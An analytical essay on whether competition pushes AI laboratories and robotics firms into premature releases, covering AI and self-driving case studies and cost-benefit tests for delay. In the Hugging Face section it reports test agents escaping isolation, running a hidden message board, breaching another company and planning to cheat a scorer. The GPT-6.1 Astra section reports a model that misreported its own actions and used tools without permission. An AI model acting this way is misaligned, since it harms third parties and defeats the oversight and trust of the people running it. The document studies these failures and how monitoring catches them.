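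OpenAI knew of the risk and had no test for it, so the update was a premature release. It is much harder to say whether commercial pressure caused this. The review mentions no deadline and no rival, and another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. If there was pressure, it may have worked through the measurements, without any executive demanding an early launch. Thumbs-up counts and A/B tests record what users like, which also keeps them using a product, and OpenAI let those measures outweigh the judgement of its own experts.

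The review is better evidence than the anonymous reports about GPT-4o and o3, because OpenAI published it under its own name and used it to admit a mistake. But it leaves out how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them, whether any escalated the matter, and who made the final decision. A tester who says that a model feels slightly off has raised a concern, but has given the person in charge very little to weigh against good test results.

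OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its evaluations of deception mostly to track progress.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. That November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

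A laboratory that drops a promise to stop regardless of what others do can defend the change with the reasoning in the race models. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, and it falls behind its rivals. The counter-argument is that a promise is most valuable when keeping it would set the company back, because that is when the company would otherwise be tempted to continue. Without the promise, staff who want to object also can no longer point to a rule that their employer has publicly agreed to follow.

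The change is on the public record, unlike the anonymous accounts of hurried testing. But it weakens a promise about what Anthropic would do in future, and does not show that the company has tested any particular model less.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach happened during internal testing, and the model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. The case therefore concerns the precautions a laboratory should take before it tests a dangerous capability.

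To measure how well several models could attack software, OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents, which work through a task on their own over a long period. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated environments and, in this test, to work separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the activity to 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

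METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Their explanation, reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

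OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the service and allowed the tests to resume, but the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

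OpenAI was already monitoring its models' reasoning in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later calculated that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

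OpenAI tested with fewer safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do. That explains why it left off the controls that restrain a model, but not why it left off a monitor, which can watch a model without restraining it. Commercial pressure could explain both the missing monitor and the lack of a longer investigation after the outage, since monitoring uses computing power and a longer investigation would have delayed research. It may also not have occurred to anyone that an evaluation needed a monitor. OpenAI did not mention a launch date or a competitor in its account as a reason for either omission.

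The outside investigation could not settle this. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to what the agents did and why. It did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood took no payment and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so their findings about the agents are fairly strong, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about the decisions people made.

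The missed warning in May matters for any engineer who plans to rely on escalation. Some staff saw the problem well over a month before the breach, but the information did not reach the people who later needed it. As far as the published account shows, no manager overruled them and nobody told them to keep quiet. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

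### When laboratories held back

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had also forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) put the pause at two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy, and the company moved staff to security and alignment work in the meantime. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

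Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify across all the leading companies, and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His objection follows from the race models, in which a laboratory has more reason to hold back if it can count on its rivals to do the same.

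OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, days or weeks before its release, is the clearest case of a laboratory giving up a planned launch. Zeff (2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI had reason to think customers would want it.

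CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to shelve the model to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised during testing. Saachi Jain told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its own actions and at asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. After the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat faults of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

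According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model on the day The Wall Street Journal reported it. A named executive explained the reasons, which makes this much firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of GPT-4o and o3. The public still cannot see the test scores or the level the model had to reach, and OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful because it is about to sell shares.

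Two features of the case made restraint easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had new products to sell while it worked on a replacement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Paying customers would also soon have noticed the faults, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

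Anthropic announced a broader set of delays two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making models more capable.

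The pause on general release is the most directly relevant to premature release, because Anthropic is withholding a product, and giving up the revenue, until one particular safeguard, its filters, improves. But the company alone decides when the filters are good enough. It dropped its unilateral commitments in February, so it can also end the pause early if a rival pulls ahead.

The six-week delay to training may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever that research finds. The estimate comes from a model and covers only the delay in training, not the value of six weeks' work on security, which was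 the stated purpose, or any effect on other laboratories' decisions.

### Did competition cause the early releases?

None of these cases shows that competition caused a premature release, because it isn't known what the company would have done without competitors. The report on o3 comes closest. In it, people with inside knowledge said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with named rivals. For GPT-4o in 2024, the sources blamed a launch date. Leadership may have chosen that date with a competitor in mind, as the lawsuits allege, but a company with no competitors can also set a date and insist on meeting it.

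The anonymous sources deserve some weight. They risked their jobs by talking, three people gave a similar account in one case and eight in the other, and OpenAI confirmed the central fact about GPT-4o. But readers cannot tell what positions these people held, how much of the testing they saw, or whether some of them spoke to both newspapers. The number of articles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Decoder, City AM and Investing.com all repeated the Financial Times's reporting on o3, so their coverage rests on a single investigation.

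The known cases may also be a biased sample. Suppose laboratories make 100 releases, 50 of them with a rival about to launch, and rush 10 of the 50 with a rival and 10 of the 50 without. Competition then makes no difference. But reporters pay more attention to a close race, so suppose they uncover 8 of the rushed releases that had a rival and only 2 of those that didn't. The public would wrongly conclude that racing was to blame, because eight of the ten known cases involved a race. The bias can also run the other way. The public doesn't hear about a laboratory that rushes a release and has loyal staff, or about one that quietly delays a launch by two weeks to finish its tests. Nobody knows how many of either there have been.

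Comparing one laboratory with itself over time does not solve the problem. OpenAI's testing went from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. Competition grew over the same two years, but OpenAI also added automatic tests, gained experience with such models and released more of them. Any of these changes could have shortened the testing.

Commercial pressure does not always lead to a premature release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had planned a launch and rivals were close behind. The sycophantic update shows that a release can also be premature without a visible deadline. Competition could still make premature releases more common, just as rain makes road accidents more common although most wet journeys end safely and some accidents happen in dry weather.

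Laboratories already have the records needed to find out whether competition cuts testing short. Each release has a test plan, a set of results and an approval date. If a laboratory disclosed these for all its releases, researchers could count how many of the planned tests it finished before each launch and check whether the proportion fell when a rival was about to release a system. They would also have to check whether the plans got shorter. The assessors that OpenAI has agreed to admit could start with that company, if their terms let them see the old plans and publish the count.

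## What do cases of self-driving cars and robots show?

The public knows more about one fatal test of a self-driving car than about any laboratory's decision to release a model. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months examining the car's data and Uber itself. Five days before the crash, an Uber manager had sent executives a written warning about the test programme, so readers can compare his claims with the NTSB's findings. A later dispute at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, also began with specific warnings, but the public has only the engineer's allegations and the company's denial.

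### How the car failed to stop

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's unfinished driving system. It carried no passengers, only a paid operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Uber was testing the system and had not released it to customers, but the test could still harm people who had no part in it, as can an AI laboratory's internal use of a new model.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's movement from its class and its earlier positions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence for Herzberg:

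| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
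| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

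The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph, and this one had about 22 metres left. When an emergency required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. After that second, it braked up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently without need.

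The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way of prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course, where it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

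The NTSB expected an unfinished system to make mistakes, but it criticised Uber for not managing a weakness that the company could foresee. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Even someone who thinks self-driving cars should reach the road before they are perfect could accept the NTSB's criticism. Uber knew of the risk and relied almost entirely on the operator to deal with it, so its tests on that road were premature.

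### One operator and no safety department

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. They gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

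Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a simpler tablet. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The decision is the clearest sign of commercial pressure in the case, though it does not show that Uber was hurrying to keep up with a rival. According to Gizmodo, Uber had also planned to open a robotaxi service in Arizona before Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which launched one there in December 2018.

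Removing the second person mattered more because people are bad at monitoring automatic systems. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that the less often a system fails, the less likely its operator is to notice when it does. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. When the company did check, it caught operators breaking its phone policy, 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018.

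Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also in charge of safety but had no experience in safety management. An engineer who wanted to stop the tests would therefore have had to persuade the person responsible for keeping them going.

Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash with two operators in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. The company set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. Some of these changes took months of engineering, but Uber had used two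 operators per car half a year before the crash and could have gone back to that at any time.

### The warning five days earlier

Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, sent his email on 13 March 2018. The Information published it that December and reported that it went to the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and blamed both the operators and the technology. TaxiPoint's *Uber warned over self-driving vehicles colliding every 15,000 miles* (2018) reports an allegation that Uber had ignored his earlier request for an investigation into a car's dangerous behaviour the previous November.

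Miller also wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). MyJoyOnline reported that he recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and immediately reviewing even minor incidents.

Miller's request for a second operator matches the investigators' findings most closely. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. Miller also complained that repeated bad driving rarely led to dismissal. Uber's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone while driving, but of the 18 it caught breaking its phone policy, it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. His complaint that managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks is consistent with the finding that Uber lacked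 proper ways of assessing risk.

Other parts of the email match the evidence less well. Miller wrote that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, but investigators ruled out Vasquez's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the Tempe crash. He also said that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, or about 14 times that month. Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may have included minor scrapes or damage during manual driving, but the gap is too wide to treat his numbers as confirmed.

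Press accounts of Miller's email do not mention the changing classifications or the delayed braking. He warned that the test programme was badly run, but did not predict how it would kill someone. But managers did not need that prediction to act on his advice. With 85% fewer cars in use, Vasquez's car would probably not have been on the road that night, and if it had been, a second person in the car might have noticed the phone or seen Herzberg.

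Miller's account should be treated with some caution because he sent the email just before leaving for another job, and by the time it became public he worked for a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But he wrote it before the crash, so he was not using hindsight, and Gizmodo noted that The Information corroborated its claims with 20 current and former employees. The executives reportedly did not reply to him, though his superior said the team would look into it. Uber halted all its road tests the day after Herzberg died, which shows how quickly it could have halted them when the email arrived.

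A dismissed Tesla manager has since alleged that severe understaffing forced overworked operators to run unsafe self-driving tests around the clock (Kenney, 2026, *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*). The claim is unproven. Like Miller, the manager blames how the company staffed its tests, and the people who run the tests can judge staffing without knowing the software in detail.

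### Who was legally responsible for Herzberg's death?

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

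Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and her phone records showed that she had been streaming video. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. The investigators' estimate of two to four seconds suggests that an attentive person could have prevented the crash, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had rarely checked how she was doing it. Her conviction established her legal fault, whereas the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its finding that Uber had an inadequate safety culture therefore did not make anyone at the company legally liable.

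### The safety engineer at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI until the company fired him in September 2025. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November, claiming that he had been fired for raising safety concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported his central complaint that executives had dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because they wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Investors had a large financial stake in that goal. A funding round in the month he was fired valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025).

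According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a detailed account of the complaint, Gruendel says that impact tests of the company's Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee.

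Engineers already use pain as a limit for robots that work in contact with people. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation, the permitted strain from a collision depends on either the pain threshold or the onset of minor injuries such as swelling. A blow at 20 times the pain threshold would be far above such a limit. But a powerful robot can be safe if it works behind a fence or reliably stops when someone comes near. The force measurements therefore matter most alongside Gruendel's other claims that the robots could not reliably sense people nearby and that employees stood close to them without the required barriers.

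Figure planned to put its robots in homes, where a fence would be impractical. Gruendel says he drew up a detailed safety plan after the chief executive, Brett Adcock, pressed him on what home use would require. He alleges that Figure presented a rigorous safety plan to investors, and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, significantly weakened it after the funding round closed. He also alleges that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

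If the documents support him, they would contain a dated safety plan and the weaker version that replaced it, which is evidence outsiders rarely get from AI laboratories. The court would still need to know why the plan changed, because companies sometimes replace a safeguard with a better one.

Gruendel says that Figure gave him a raise and a favourable review in the summer, then fired him on 2 September, after he had made a series of written complaints. He says the company attributed the dismissal to a "change in business direction". A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods". A good review about five weeks before the dismissal casts some doubt on the second explanation. But the timing can't prove why Figure dismissed him, and the court will have to apply the law on wrongful dismissal. Figure could also point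 to a public post from 30 June in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward approach", although the post was mainly about the robot's battery.

When Gruendel's suit became public in November 2025, Figure had not yet responded in court. No ruling on his allegations is publicly known, so they remain unproven.

### Is it easier to show that a machine is not ready?

When a machine can hit someone, a safety engineer can measure the impact. If Gruendel's figures are right, another laboratory could repeat the impact tests and compare the results with known thresholds for pain and injury. METR had no such fixed standard when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the engineer claims xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned of safety risks and discriminatory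 bias in its chatbot Grok. He may also lack a fixed standard, because people can disagree about what counts as bias in a chatbot's answer far more easily than about whether a robot's arm can break a bone.

The advantage is smaller before an accident. No federal standard said how well a self-driving car had to recognise pedestrians, and the NTSB accepted that one would be hard to write. Someone at Uber could have pointed to 50,000 trips along the route as evidence that the system was safe. The crash then showed which weaknesses mattered, and engineers could rerun it with different software to see whether the car would have stopped. With a language model, the harm may develop over months of conversation and depend partly on what the user does, so it is harder to tell what a different version would have changed.

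Investigators of the Tempe crash were also able to examine staffing, training, discipline and the state's oversight of testing, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. Vasquez told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her account, and police obtained streaming-service records of what her phone had been playing. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed with OpenAI to leave its safeguards out of their inquiry. In Gruendel's case, a court can order Figure to hand over its test results and internal messages. Courts can order the same of AI laboratories, but only after someone has sued them.

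Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing, and the governor suspended the company's permission to test only after Herzberg had died. Federal safety reports were voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making these reports compulsory and asked Arizona to have experts review each company's safety plan before allowing it to test. Such a review would have let someone outside Uber question the use of a single operator before the cars went onto the road.

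## Can releasing early be the right decision?

Every extra week of testing delays any good a system would do, and some faults appear only when people use it. A company can therefore be right to release a system it knows is imperfect. Whether the known risks call for more testing depends on how much harm a delay would prevent and how much benefit it would postpone.

### Learning from use

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, makes the company's case for iterative deployment, or releasing AI systems in steps. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can) to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers would get little useful practice beforehand and should treat each system with more caution than its apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that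 it at first withheld for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that releasing in steps gives society time to adapt and lets people have the benefits sooner.

There is good evidence that using a system reveals faults that testing misses. OpenAI's tests missed both the misbehaviour of its model for long tasks and the flattery of the 2025 GPT-4o update. Only a small, monitored group of staff encountered the misbehaviour, but the flattery reached the general public. The chance to learn from use is therefore a much better argument for a small, reversible release than for a large one.

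The argument also depends on the next system resembling the last. OpenAI itself warned that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Danger can rise suddenly even when capability improves steadily. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may be nearly harmless, while its successor can do all ten. OpenAI accepted that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools it had developed.

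Delaying a release can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. If defenders get a model late, they have less time to repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. But the same model can help attackers, as OpenAI acknowledges, so this is mainly a reason to give defenders access first.

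Another argument for releasing early is competition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a careful company waits while a careless one launches, customers may end up with the more dangerous product. However, any company in a race, careful or careless, can make this argument.

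### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he argued that the trial and error OpenAI calls iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

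An example shows why the second half of Robinson's claim matters more. Suppose that the lessons from each release cut the chance of a serious failure at the next by a fifth, while the harm from such a failure doubles. Expected harm then grows by 60% with each release, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The company would have to halve the chance of failure at each release to keep expected harm from growing. Nobody has measured either rate for AI models, so the example shows only how Robinson could be right.

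Robinson wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

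*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay from 华尔街见闻, gives more of his reasoning. Robinson, who also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, wrote that to his knowledge he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. He recommended that AI companies borrow more from such industries. He also wanted researchers to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds markedly stronger ones. One of his examples was a training run in which a monitor raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

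Constantin reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied in a statement to Bloomberg, saying the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson and OpenAI agree about more than their exchange suggests. In 2025 OpenAI had already named nuclear power and aerospace as models for its own layered defences, in which every layer would have to fail before an accident could happen. They disagree about whether the company works that way in practice. The Hugging Face breach supports Robinson, because OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for those tests, but the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the week before his essay appeared supports the company.

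Robinson's examples also concern more than release dates, because a later public launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach or the slow response to the alarm in training.

### The cost of waiting for better self-driving cars

The best-known numerical case for early release concerns self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, compared two policies: allowing the cars onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

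Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
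| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference comes from the first few years. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of all miles that year, they would have saved roughly 185 lives. The large gains come later, when the cars are much safer and much more common. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and customers have been buying them for 20 years by 2040, when the late scenario begins.

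The result depends heavily on how self-driving cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve mainly through driving, so wide use makes them safer sooner. If developers could make rapid progress with simulations and small test fleets, waiting might cause few or no extra deaths. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges this possibility but treats it as implausible.

The agreement among 500 scenarios is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they can share the same assumption. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user chooses how fast the cars spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. It doesn't predict either rate. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress (2017) and said experts had not agreed on how to compare the cars with human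 drivers. Without such a measure, no regulator can tell when a car has become 10% safer. The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or speeding.

Kalra herself told RAND that the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

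Even if all its assumptions hold, the study does not justify Uber's tests in Tempe, because it starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, and nobody had shown that Uber's were. A self-driving car also replaces a driver who might have killed someone, but many AI releases replace no comparable risk. A model with new hacking abilities, for example, may add a danger without removing an existing one.

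### A test for delay

Suppose a laboratory is ready to launch a model that it thinks has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect. If the defect reached the public, it would do $5 billion of harm. Four more weeks of testing would have a 50% chance of finding the defect if it exists, and engineers could then repair it. The testing would therefore prevent an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $50 million of harm. Delay costs $10 million a week, or $40 million in all, so the laboratory should wait.

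Now suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while other people bore the rest. Waiting would save the company $10 million but cost it $40 million, so it releases. With these numbers, the company has a financial reason to wait only if it would bear more than 80% of the harm.

The cost of delay needs the same scrutiny. If $6 million of the weekly $10 million is revenue that would go to a rival with an equally good and safe product, the company loses that money but society doesn't, so waiting costs society $4 million a week. A company that looks only at its revenue can also underestimate the cost, because users may value a product at more than they pay for it.

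The test can also show how long to wait. Suppose each week of testing has the same chance of finding a defect that earlier weeks missed. The four weeks are then worth about $15.9 million, $13.4 million, $11.3 million and $9.5 million. The fourth week is worth less than the $10 million it costs, so three weeks of testing would be slightly better than four. The test therefore cannot justify an engineer's request for testing without an end date, even if the case for the first week is strong.

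A staged release can be better than either launching or waiting. Suppose the laboratory gives a tenth of its users access for four weeks, which exposes them to a tenth of the harm but reveals the defect 80% of the time. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Decision | Harm | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Test for four more weeks, then release | 50 | 40 | 90 |
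| Release to a tenth of users, then to everyone | 30 | 36 | 66 |

This is iterative deployment at its best, and it works because a smaller release does less harm. That is true of sycophancy, which harms users one at a time. But if a single user could do the whole $5 billion of damage, for example by getting help with a cyberattack on a power grid, limiting access to a tenth of users might barely reduce the risk. The delay would then cost the company $36 million and provide little protection.

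The same calculation can include the argument about careless rivals. Suppose a fifth of the users would leave for a rival during the four weeks of testing and never return, and that harm is proportional to the number of users. If the rival's product has a 6% chance of the same defect, the users who leave face $60 million of expected harm and those who stay face $40 million. The total is $100 million, the same as it would have been without the delay. But if the rival's product is only as risky as the untested model, at 2%, the total falls to $60 million. A company that says it must launch to keep customers away from something worse should therefore be able to say how many would leave and how much worse the alternative is.

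### When the test fails

The test treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain, moderate loss. That is reasonable for a company that makes many such decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but it is a poor guide when one bad outcome would leave no later decisions to make up for it. A developer that takes a 2% risk of irreversible disaster at each of 20 releases has about a one in three chance of causing one, even if each release looked safe enough.

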